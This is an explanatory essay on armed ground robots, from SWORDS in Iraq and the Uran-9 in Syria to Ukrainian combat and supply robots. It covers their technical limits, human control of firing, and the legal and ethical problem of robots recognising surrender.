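In the summer of 2007 the United States sent three robots called SWORDS (special weapons observation remote reconnaissance direct action system) to Iraq. Each carried an M249 light machine gun that a soldier controlled from a terminal. Magnuson describes them in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* as the first armed ground robots on a battlefield. Their developers wanted them to patrol streets, but senior Army leaders considered this unsafe and kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags.

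Kevin Fahey, who was in charge of the Army's ground combat systems, said that a turret had moved without a command. The gun never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". The Army had rushed development to meet an urgent request. Fahey warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 or 20 years. *Gun-toting robots*, a later magazine article, adds that a child could have sneaked up on a SWORDS robot and defeated it with a baseball bat.

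Robert Quinn, an executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, asked why anyone would want a robot that is not allowed to move when a tripod would hold the gun just as well. He also pointed out that the Army had no tactics for armed robots and could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with. The Army authorised the purchase of 80 more but never fielded them.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

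The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle that looks like a small tank. It weighs eleven tons, according to The National Interest's *One of Russia's Newest Pieces of Military Hardware* (2018), and carries a 30 mm automatic cannon and 7.62 mm machine guns. Bendett reports in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) that Russia designed it to work in teams of three or four, up to 3 km from the operator, or 6 km for a whole team.

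Russia tried it out in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at one of the defence ministry's institutes, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives his findings:

| Aspect | Result in Syria |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 m on average among low buildings |
| Lost links | 17 of up to a minute, and two of up to an hour and a half |
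| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, which needed frequent repair in the field |
| Sights | Could detect and identify targets at 2 km at most; one optical station produced many false signals and missed the enemy's own sights |
| Cannon | Six delays in firing and one complete failure |
| Firing on the move | Impossible, because the weapons, sights and sensors had no stabilisation |

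The short control range removed much of the reason for using a robot. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that operators 300 m behind the Uran-9 are probably within reach of the same enemy. The article attributes the lost links to hills and buildings, which interrupt signals to a ground vehicle far more than signals to a high-flying drone.

Neither Defence Blog nor Bendett gives the number of missions or hours of driving, so the 19 lost links do not provide a failure rate. Losing control for a minute may do little harm if the vehicle is parked, but an hour and a half gives the enemy time to destroy or capture it. Any troops counting on its cannon would also be without it for that time.

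The Uran-9 had to stop to shoot because it lacked stabilisation. A stabilised gun stays on target while the vehicle rocks. Without stabilisation, a tilt of one degree moves the point of aim by about 17 m at a range of 1 km. Bendett noticed a hint of this in a Russian promotional video, in which the Uran-9 fired its machine guns while moving but its cannon only at a standstill. The video also showed it driving across a large open field, terrain quite unlike a Syrian town.

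Anisimov also thought that an operator at a safe distance from a ground robot might struggle to understand what was happening around it and react in time. He expected unmanned ground systems to remain ineffective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He advised using them until then against fixed, fortified positions, preferably from a standstill and for a single mission, with repair crews close by. He said they should always accompany other forces, because otherwise a breakdown could ruin the operation.

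These findings come from press accounts of a single talk, and Bendett qualifies them with "if true". But a defence ministry researcher had little to gain by exaggerating the faults of a Russian weapon. Kohanets reports in *From Hype to Humiliation* that Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 but has not deployed it in Ukraine.

### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The Droid TW 12.7 is a tracked vehicle with a remotely controlled turret, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. It carries a 12.7 mm M2 Browning heavy machine gun and 300 rounds, and costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to company figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

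NC13, a unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, used one in place of an infantry team. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych (call sign Makar), told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that his soldiers had worked on supply and evacuation until summer 2025, then turned to attacks. Holding this position was one of their first two large operations.

Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) describes the defence, based on an interview with a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps, which includes the brigade. Drones continuously watched the approaches to the crossroads and reported any movement. When they confirmed a threat, the operator, about 10 km away, received a signal and fired the machine gun. The spokesperson said that the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough and that no Ukrainians died.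 *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, carries the corps's own announcement, which also reports no losses and says the operators were in a secure shelter.

The robot had to leave its post regularly for ammunition and power. Zinkevych said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* that it drove back every two days to a crew about 4 km behind the front. The crew serviced and reloaded the gun and recharged the battery. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries with its own money. On that schedule, the robot could have fired at most about 6,900 rounds in 45 days, or roughly 150 a day.

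Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* retells a different account, which Zinkevych gave DevDroid. In this version, the robot drove out each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening. Four hours of maintenance in every 48 would leave the crossroads without the gun for about 8% of the time, plus the journeys, while nightly withdrawals would do so for perhaps half the time. Neither article reports what guarded the crossroads while the robot was away.

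Other details also conflict. The corps describes the defence of one key intersection, but Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot moved between several positions at the request of a local command post. Washington Technology dates the defence to the summer of 2025 and Business Insider to December. DevDroid had published the commander's account by November, so December can't be right and is probably when the corps released its video. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reports that the Russians never realised they were fighting a machine and never hit it. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that they tried several times to destroy it and failed. Both could be true if the Russians shelled the position without knowing what was in it.

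All of this comes from the unit, its corps and the manufacturer. The corps's video shows the robot firing at a target outside the picture, which confirms that the gun worked but not that the robot held a position for 45 days. DevDroid sells the robot, and NC13 raises money from the public to develop more of them, so both benefit from the story. Washington Technology and Business Insider give no figures for the Russian attacks or casualties. It is plausible that the robot did an infantry team's job for six weeks, but it is unclear how hard the Russians attacked.

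### Why the Droid did better

| | Uran-9 | Droid TW 12.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reconnaissance and fire support in towns | Firing from prepared positions |
| Operator's distance | 300–500 m in practice | About 10 km |
| Operator's view | The vehicle's own sights, up to 2 km | The turret's camera, plus drones overhead |
| Weapon | 30 mm cannon and machine guns | One 12.7 mm machine gun |
| Size or price | Eleven tons | $26,000–29,000 |
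| Main source | A Russian defence ministry researcher | The unit, its corps and the maker |

The Droid had an easier task. It drove a few kilometres over familiar ground and fired from a standstill, so it did not need a stabilised gun or a link that worked everywhere along a changing route. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* reports that NC13 converted an old infantry position for a robot with a Browning. A stationary robot has to be dug in like this or the enemy will soon destroy it.

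American forces had used their robots behind sandbags in Iraq in much the same way, and Quinn's question about the tripod applies here too. But someone has to carry a gun on a tripod to its position. Ukrainska Pravda describes how the enemy may spot and kill soldiers as they haul a heavy grenade launcher and its ammunition forward by hand. A robot carries the gun forward, fires it and brings it back for reloading, so its mobility is useful even if it never fires while moving.

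NC13 also did much of what Anisimov had recommended in 2018. Its robot fought while stationary, with a repair crew a short drive away and other forces, in this case drones, working alongside it. NC13 departed from his advice mainly by using the same robot repeatedly.

The drones showed the operator what the turret camera could not. A camera close to the ground may show a figure at the edge of a wood but not the ten others behind it, or whether the figure is carrying a wounded comrade. A drone can show both, and can follow people for some time before they come within range of the gun, which gives the operator more evidence about who they are and more time to decide. The defence then depends on at least two links, one to the gun and one to the drones.

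A fixed position also narrowed the area the operator had to watch. Zinkevych told Ukrainska Pravda that his operators set a sector, which the turret scans automatically. When the software detects movement or heat, it tracks the source and alerts the operator. A sector 30 degrees wide and 1 km deep covers about a quarter of a square kilometre, one twelfth of the full circle. If the sector faces the enemy at a crossroads that civilians have left, nearly everyone who enters it is likely to be a combatant, so the software will raise far fewer false alarms than in a busy town. But a heat signature there could still belong to a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

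The low price let commanders take risks with the robots. Zinkevych told DevDroid that sending a person to recover a robot is unacceptable, and that his unit sends another robot if it can. The think tank CEPA gives higher prices than Euromaidan Press, at about $30,000 for a DevDroid robot and $50,000 with a Browning. Even these are low for a weapon that replaces soldiers at a dangerous post.

Despite the Droid's success, engineers have not fully solved the Uran-9's problems. According to Zinkevych, no turret on the market can keep an automatic grenade launcher steady enough to fire on the move. A jammed round still disables a robot's gun until someone reaches it, although some manufacturers have begun to fit remote reloading systems. Vibration loosens bolts and damages electronics, so crews inspect everything after each mission. When the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute tested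 robots from 13 manufacturers with live fire, only five passed. In a trial that Defence Leaders describes, operators in a bunker with a restricted view had to drive robots 6 or 7 km, crossing rough ground, and then shoot accurately.

### From defence to attack

Attacking with robots is harder, because they have to cross unfamiliar ground under enemy fire. Ukrainska Pravda reports that their most effective role in attacks has been to advance without soldiers and draw fire, so that the enemy reveals its positions. In one assault Zinkevych described, a robot full of explosives first blew up a Russian position. Another drove alongside the infantry and attacked on command, while a third fired grenades to cover them. Russian artillery still killed one of the soldiers.

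Ukrainian units have since tried larger attacks. CEPA reports that in February 2026 they cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk with ground robots and drones, without sending in any soldiers. In some attacks, Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots. In November, Russian social media channels described an assault by 28 armed robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two of the robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight were mobile bombs. The channels claimed that Russian forces had repelled the attack.

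In an offensive in the autumn of 2026, NC13 used large drones to drop explosive-laden ground robots close to their targets, Tucha reports. A robot delivered by air avoids the ditches and mines along the way, but it must be light enough for the drone to lift.

### Mostly supply and evacuation

Ukraine mainly uses ground robots to carry things, though armed robots get much of the attention. The defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly number rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, or more than a thousand a day. Units record each mission in Ukraine's battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, check the results.

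These figures exclude combat missions, so they do not show what share of the robots is armed. The best estimate comes from Tencore, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, which expected demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026, with 10–15% carrying weapons, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarising a BBC report. That would be 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Rozouvan (2026, *DDAC 2026*) that aerial drones carry out more than 70% of successful assault missions, while ground robots carry out only "a very small portion" of lethal attacks.

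Even NC13, which carries out only combat missions, reported just over 60 assaults and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months, or about 18 a month. The unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but this is the number of people it would otherwise have sent on those missions, not the number who would have died. Zinkevych said that destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sends two explosive robots instead.

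Official counts can differ widely. Ukraine's defence minister put the number of missions in April 2026 at more than 7,000, according to CEPA. An official at Brave1 told David Kirichenko, a journalist writing in the Milwaukee Independent, that it was more than 10,000. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally is only 3,213 since 2022. Such discrepancies are too small to explain the rise in supply missions, but the exact totals should be treated with some caution.

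Pavel Shurmei of the Kastuś Kalinoŭski Regiment, a unit of Belarusian volunteers, told Kirichenko that his regiment had experimented with machine-gun robots but now uses ground robots mainly for logistics. The 3rd Assault Brigade uses both armed and logistics robots, but leaves supply and evacuation to a separate unit called NOVA.

There are good reasons to use ground robots for supply rather than combat. An armed robot has to stay near the enemy, where small explosive drones target it, and once it runs out of ammunition it is useless until someone reloads it by hand. The corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition. A supply robot can drop its load and leave, and its operator does not have to identify anyone as a lawful target. Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told Kirichenko that combat robots remain uncommon because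 armies are still working out how to use them at scale, which was also Quinn's complaint in Iraq.

### Jamming, hills and cable

Nearly all these missions depend on a link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or bad weather can interrupt, according to RAND.

Jamming gets worse as a robot advances, because the robot moves away from its operator and towards the jammer. In open space, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Ukrainska Pravda reports that armed robots work one to two kilometres from enemy positions. If the operator is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power is 2 km away, the jammer's signal reaches the robot

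(10/2)² = 25

times as strong as the operator's commands. Low over flat ground, reflections weaken distant signals further, and strength falls roughly with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's advantage is then (10/2)⁴ = 625. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can offset part of this, but the robot's position still favours the jammer.

Hills and buildings can block the signal even without enemy interference, as they did in Syria. One remedy is a mesh network, in which drones, robots and ground stations relay commands to one another. A drone above a hill can then reach a robot behind it. Ryan O'Leary, a former commander of a volunteer unit in Ukraine, told Kirichenko that such networks are practically a prerequisite for using ground robots in large numbers. Some Ukrainian robots use Starlink satellites instead. A hill between the operator and the robot does not block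 a satellite link, but the robot needs a clear view of the sky.

Fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but the robot unrolls it while driving, so it can snag on branches or rubble and break. On the way back, the robot also has to avoid running over the cable it has already laid. A robot that leaves its post every two days to reload, as the Droid reportedly did, would probably need new cable for many of its trips.

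A robot that can drive itself depends less on the link to its operator. DevDroid is developing a system that brings a robot home if it loses contact, according to DroneXL. Other Ukrainian robots already drive themselves for most of a journey. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that a supply robot of the Khartiia corps covered 93% of a 20 km route near Kharkiv by itself, and the operator drove the other 1.4 km. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, December 2026) reports a longer mission with software from Tencore. The company called it a world first, though in an interview a few weeks earlier it had said only "maybe" about its first combat mission.

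The Khartiia robot had more help than the vehicles in RACER. Before the mission, another system travelled the route and scanned it with lasers to make a three-dimensional model. During the drive, the robot used its cameras to find the road, its edges and obstacles, and the operator could change the route or set the speed for each section. This is more like the 2005 DARPA race, which followed a prepared route along desert tracks, than driving across unknown country. This method suits supply work, because the same robots travel the same roads many times, but shelling can change a road after the scan.

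The commander of Khartiia's ground robot battalion said the operator's role changes from driver to dispatcher. He hopes one operator will eventually supervise several vehicles, which would also help an army short of soldiers.

Self-driving helps an armed robot less. The Droid spent most of its time standing still, and its operator needed the link to see the target and fire. Sending a picture clear and prompt enough to identify a person demands more of the link than sending an occasional message to change route. An army could choose firing positions with good reception, and a route planner could penalize places without it, but the best view of the enemy may be from a hollow that no signal reaches. The commander can then either accept that the robot won't fire or let it fire without an operator.

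### Why Ukrainian operators keep the decision to fire

Ukrainian soldiers and officials generally oppose letting robots decide when to fire. DroneXL reports that human operators make every such decision, and describes this as a deliberate policy, not a technical limit. The deputy commander of a tank battalion in Ukraine's 33rd Brigade, call sign Afghan, explained that a robot could misidentify someone or attack a civilian. Ukrainska Pravda also cites the risk of friendly fire, which is serious where small groups from both armies move through the same woods and ruins.

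The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainian forces are still fighting in places where civilians live, including children and old people. She said Ukrainians oppose letting robots decide to kill there. Ukraine is fighting mostly on its own territory, so a robot's mistakes would often harm the people it is meant to protect.

These reasons would weaken if machines got better at recognising people, or if the robot worked only where civilians could not be. A Ukrainian military official gave Washington Technology a reason that would still apply: "Everything that happens in war must be controlled and coordinated by a soldier." The official added that the robots' missions carry a high level of responsibility. On this view, someone has to answer for each attack, however accurate the software is.

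Human control does not prevent every mistake. An operator 10 km away, looking at a blurred heat image, may still confuse a civilian with a soldier, and one who has learned to trust the software's alerts may approve them without much thought. Ukrainska Pravda reports that one operator can control three or four sectors at once. That is manageable when little is happening, but if the enemy attacks in several sectors together, the operator has much less time to examine each target.

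The distinction between aiding an operator and replacing one is also less clear than official policy suggests. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* describes Ukraine's goal as a high level of automation in which a human always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. The Khartiia robot decides how to manoeuvre for most of its route, so Ukraine applies this principle less strictly to movement. Kirichenko reports that in June 2026 the 3rd Army Corps presented a robotic air-defence system that can track and engage aerial targets autonomously. Attack drones have no one aboard, so firing at one by mistake is less likely to kill someone than firing at a figure on the ground, although stray rounds can still endanger people below.

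Turrets with grenade launchers are harder to classify. Zinkevych told Ukrainska Pravda that an operator can mark the boundaries of a wood, and that the turret will then "independently engage" any infantry moving inside them, sweeping its fire back and forth. This could mean that the operator has seen the soldiers and orders the attack, and the software only spreads the grenades over the area the operator chose. It could also mean that the turret detects the movement and opens fire by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition.

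In the longer term, DevDroid wants to build a robot that drives to a chosen place by itself, fires if enemy soldiers advance, and returns after a set time, according to DroneXL. Such a robot could defend a crossroads like the one in 2025 even if jamming cut its radio link. The last human decision might then be the order to send it out, hours before anyone came into view.

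## Soldiers who surrender to robots

Since 2025, Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots and aerial drones, sometimes with no Ukrainian soldier in sight. Remote operators controlled these machines, so a person could notice the surrender attempt and hold fire. A robot that chose its own targets would have to recognise the attempt by itself.

### The assault of June 2025

The best-documented case took place in Kharkiv region, where Ukrainian troops had tried for two weeks to retake two fortified positions in a line of trees. O'Grady and Korolchuk (2025) reconstructed the attack in *Ukraine's Land Drone Use Doubles As Russian Troops Fear Of Them Grows* for the Washington Post, using the 3rd Assault Brigade's footage and interviews with its commanders. An aerial drone hit the barricade in front of a dugout, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines toppled in and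 exploded. The crew then sent a second robot, which stopped a few feet from the entrance. Before they set it off, a Russian soldier put his head out and held up a piece of cardboard that read "WE WANT TO SURRENDER".

The robot had no camera, so its operator steered it using video from a reconnaissance drone overhead. The drone's crew saw the sign, flew lower to show they had understood, and tilted the drone to point the way. Two men came out without weapons or body armour, holding the sign between them. They followed the drone down a lane to Ukrainian soldiers, who ordered them to the ground and took them into custody. One of the drone's operators gives a similar account in *Why Ukraine Remains the World’s Most Innovative War Machine*.

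The men survived partly because the crew took their time. If the second robot had exploded on arrival, as the first did, no one would have seen the sign. The commander who oversaw the attack feared a trap, but waiting put only a $1,500 robot at risk.

*Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the brigade announced the operation on 9 July 2025 as the first surrender to ground robots in history. CNN's *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) describes a similar claim by the unit's commander as hard to corroborate. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account of the same brigade, in which a robot fired a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", and 17 Russians came out. This may have been another attack, or the same one exaggerated as the story was retold.

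In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned machines had taken an enemy position without infantry and that its occupiers had surrendered. RAND discussed this as a new milestone, but Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) identifies it as the 2025 assault. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that Zelensky did not name the operation, and suggests that he meant an attack by the Khartiia brigade in December 2025. Defense One's explanation fits better, because reports of Khartiia's attack mention no prisoners, only Russian corpses that soldiers found when they entered the position. eWeek's *Ukraine Captures Russian Position Using Only Robots in Historic First* quotes the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak, who thought the position Zelensky described was probably small and secondary.

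### Later surrenders

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a Droid TW 7.62, a ground robot with a lighter machine gun than the robot that reportedly held a crossroads for 45 days. The manufacturer's video shows them walking up to the robot one by one, taking off their gear and lying down, according to Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026). The article calls the robot autonomous but also says it works under remote supervision. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes it as remotely piloted.

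This robot probably did not work alone either. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* notes that one of the men looks up as if at a drone, and Futurism's *Sir Render* reports that a drone also appears to be watching them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* lists the case among several in which operators kept prisoners in view until ground forces could collect them.

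Russian soldiers near Huliaipole surrendered to a robot without knowing it was one. They heard a machine gun close by and gave up, a Ukrainian instructor with the call sign Mengel says in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). Ukrainian soldiers following the robot took them prisoner. Mengel adds that his side values prisoners because it can exchange them for captured Ukrainians, which gives operators a practical reason to hold fire.

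Soldiers began surrendering to aerial drones earlier. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) discusses "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project that invites Russian soldiers to surrender this way. According to 404 Media, a soldier could arrange a meeting by text message, wait for the drone and follow it with his hands up. Others surrendered without arranging a meeting. ArmyInform's *Sick convicts and a deceived kenyan* (2025) describes a group of men who were chased through a forest by drones for two hours before they dropped their weapons and waved at the camera. The men took it as acceptance when the drone hovered without dropping its munitions, and its pilot guided them out with a flashlight.

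Following a drone into captivity can be dangerous. ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners* (2026) reports that four Russians left a dugout on orders from a drone's loudspeaker, that a Russian drone then attacked them, and that two survived.

The largest claim dates from autumn 2026, when Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an offensive called Vivaldi. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces dropped armed robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines and controlled them remotely. The robots were only part of the reason for the surrenders. A Ukrainian officer told NV that the Russians were encircled and short of supplies (*Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, 2026), and video shows human guards leading them away.

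Nearly all the evidence for these cases comes from the captors or, in the Lyman case, from a company that sells the robot. The Washington Post examined footage and interviewed commanders but quoted no prisoners. CNN could not verify the Vivaldi video. Russian military bloggers did complain about the supply shortages and command failures behind the surrenders, which supports part of the Ukrainian account. Ukraine's defence minister claims more than 100 surrenders to unmanned systems in one winter, but that figure does not separate ground robots from aerial drones. Units choose which videos to publish, so the footage cannot be used to estimate how often soldiers died trying to surrender.

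### Who is out of the fight

Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I* bans attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, which includes anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. A person loses this protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape. A wound alone doesn't protect a soldier, so one with a broken leg who keeps firing remains a lawful target. But a soldier whose wounds leave him helpless is protected even if he gives no signal.

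Legal scholars have proposed three elements for a valid surrender:

1. The person performs a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight.
2. In the circumstances, the opposing force could reasonably be expected to notice the offer.
3. The person submits unconditionally to the captors' authority.

The June 2025 surrender met all three elements. The men held up a sign, a drone was watching in daylight, and they went where it led them. The third element is the hardest to establish with a robot, which cannot search or restrain anyone. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, from DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, divides surrender into attempted, processing and completed stages and considers what force the law allows at each. Soldiers who follow a drone have offered to surrender, but no one has yet taken custody of them.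 Throughout a 400 m walk, which takes about five minutes, the operator has to judge whether a man who stumbles or turns aside is trying to escape.

Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* and also those who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. An army therefore cannot avoid the rule by failing to look. When the attacker uses a robot, however, "the circumstances" could mean what a soldier standing there would have noticed, or only what the robot's sensors recorded. The second reading would reward an army for sending robots with poor sensors.

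The law does not require troops to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, but it forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons, notes this prohibition.

### What a machine would have to recognise

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines surrender as putting up one's hands, throwing away weapons, raising a white flag, or expressing the same intention "in any other suitable fashion". A programmer cannot list every suitable fashion in advance. Software that looked for raised hands might have missed the two men in June 2025, who were holding a piece of cardboard. A man waving at a drone might be surrendering or signalling to a comrade.

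The first detailed study of this problem is *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), by Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. He argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Surrendering soldiers intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's power. They also want the enemy to notice this, and mean to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. Sparrow thinks people are good at such judgements because their ancestors evolved to read one another's minds. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn to make them, but in 2015 he expected this to take perhaps several decades.

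Finding soldiers is easier than interpreting what they do. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Under this rule, a man who throws his rifle 2 m away would stop being a target, but one who drops it at his feet and raises his hands would remain one, as would a wounded man lying on his rifle.

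Posture is no more reliable. The soldiers near Lyman lay on the ground to surrender, but soldiers also lie down to take cover or aim, and the badly wounded lie where they fall. A low camera makes these cases harder to tell apart. A man lying down, 25 cm high, fills about a seventh as many rows of pixels as a man standing 1.75 m tall at the same distance, and long grass may hide him completely. Watching for movement helps only partly, because an unconscious man and a sniper may both lie still for an hour.

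A person lying still is also a problem for the driving software, which may steer around a body in the open but drive over one in tall grass. The driving and targeting programs could classify the same body differently, one as a low obstacle to avoid and the other as an enemy soldier to track. If prisoners lie down beside a robot, as they did near Lyman, it must stay still or reverse very carefully.

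Soldiers can also fake surrender. Doing so in order to attack is perfidy, which the law of war forbids. A robot that spared everyone with raised hands would be easy to cheat, because soldiers could raise their hands when it approached and resume fighting once it left. If it fired on anyone it suspected of cheating, it would kill people who meant to surrender. Sparrow argues that even if a unit has faked a surrender once, the robot would need great confidence that the unit was doing so again.

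He adds that surrendering to robots could cause problems even if nobody cheats. If a robot accepts a surrender but no troops come to collect the prisoners, the prisoners may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. The robot's side might then start to treat every surrender to a robot as a trick.

### Unlawful in itself or only in some uses?

Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either, and armies use them lawfully. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes before it hits. If the target surrenders in that time, he writes, destroying it is a tragedy but not a war crime, provided it was a legitimate target and showed no sign of surrender at launch. He therefore does not consider a weapon unethical merely because it cannot recognise surrender. He leaves the question of legality to lawyers.

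He distinguishes uses by how far the weapon's attack is from the last human judgement. A weapon is on a "tight leash" if a person launches it at targets already under observation and it strikes soon afterwards. A weapon on a "long leash" may search or wait for a long time, or choose among targets that no one has seen. A robot that an operator sends at a dugout under observation is close to the tight leash. A robot that guards a crossroads for weeks and fires without an operator would be on a long leash.

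A hypothetical example shows how much a last-minute human check can matter. Suppose a robot with little human supervision engages 200 people who match its target description, and 5% of them are surrendering or helpless. If it recognises and spares 80% of those ten people, it still attacks two. Now suppose a person checks each of the 200 just before launch, and only one in 1,000 surrenders between the check and impact. A robot that cannot recognise surrender would then attack 0.2 surrendering people on average.

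The 5% would also vary with the mission. Robots dropped behind the lines against a surrounded, hungry force, as in Vivaldi, could meet many people who want to surrender, so a low average risk over a whole war would be a poor guide to the risk in that operation.

Sparrow describes two objections to the long leash. First, a commander who calculates beforehand that few surrendered people will die has not checked whether any particular person has surrendered. This may not satisfy the duty to take precautions if that duty is owed to each person. Second, sending a machine that will miss some attempts to surrender may resemble an order to give no quarter, though the commander may sincerely wish the machine could recognise them. The second objection depends on whether the ban on denying quarter only forbids doing so deliberately or also requires armies to preserve the opportunity to surrender.

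Sparrow rejects some writers' view that soldiers can surrender only if a unit is there to take control of them. On that view, no one could surrender to a robot alone, so the robot would have no surrender to recognise. Sparrow argues that this excuse, if true, would rule out using robots on a long leash altogether.

Defenders of autonomous weapons would judge them by existing law. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, ask whether these weapons comply with it and note that it has never required a fair fight. Sparrow cites Schmitt for the view that the person who authorises the launch is responsible for what follows. Sparrow replies that if launching the weapon counts as attacking everyone it might strike, a wider search makes it more likely that the person responsible has attacked someone who had surrendered.

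Arkin's standard would allow a robot that recognises surrender at least as well as soldiers actually do in battle. Sparrow sets out two stricter standards. One requires the robot to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check whether someone is surrendering, and the other requires near-perfect accuracy. Arkin's standard would save lives if robots did replace soldiers who make more mistakes. But soldiers' actual performance includes some negligence, and a person surrendering to a robot has the same right to a careful check as one surrendering to a human.

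*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that autonomous weapons cannot recognise subtle signs of surrender or incapacity. It concludes that, despite their "very real limitations", modern autonomous weapons are a step towards less brutal warfare. That may be true when a precise weapon replaces heavy shelling, which gives soldiers in a trench little chance to surrender, but it is less convincing when a robot replaces infantry, who can shout to the enemy and take prisoners.

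Sparrow is undecided about the long leash. He compares it with mines, which also attack long after anyone has chosen a target. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the law still permits anti-tank mines, even though these mines cannot recognise surrender. The comparison supports limiting particular uses more than banning every weapon with this defect.

### Agreed signals

Soldiers could carry a beacon that sends an internationally agreed surrender signal. A robot could detect it far more reliably than it could interpret a gesture. Sparrow considers beacons plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier, and least of all for irregular fighters. Beacons would solve the problem only if armies stopped recognising other surrender signals from people facing robots, and a soldier who had lost his beacon could then raise his hands and still be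 a lawful target.

The Ukrainian cases suggest further difficulties with beacons. Officers could withhold them from troops they did not trust, whereas the men in Kharkiv region needed only cardboard and something to write with. A radio signal might also alert a soldier's own side, and the Russian drone attack on surrendering men shows how dangerous that could be. "I Want to Live" is more workable as an agreed signal because it uses ordinary phones and gestures, but a drone crew must still interpret what happens.

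### Limits on places and targets

Sparrow thinks the most promising remedy is to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender. Tank crews usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches, and stand on or beside the vehicle, which software might learn to recognise. Infantry in towns and jungle are the hardest case, and armed ground robots mostly face them.

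An army could instead allow the robot to attack only other unmanned machines, which have no crew who might surrender. The robot would still have to establish that a vehicle is unmanned before attacking it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes existing systems that fire at simple targets such as incoming projectiles, with a user nearby who can switch them off. A ground robot could guard a position against drones in this way, but it could not replace the infantry there.

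Another option is to let a robot fire only at people who are shooting. This would protect most people who are surrendering or helpless, and soldiers could make themselves safe by ceasing fire. Sparrow objects that troops would stop shooting when the robot came near, which is lawful, and that the robot could not attack soldiers moving into position. The rule would also work better for a robot that fires single aimed shots than for one full of mines. If one man in a dugout is firing while another lies unconscious beside him, the explosion would hit both.

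Arming robots with less lethal weapons would reduce deaths but not eliminate them. Rubber bullets can kill, and an attempt to disable a gun may injure its crew. Sparrow argues that people who have surrendered also have a right not to be attacked with less lethal weapons.

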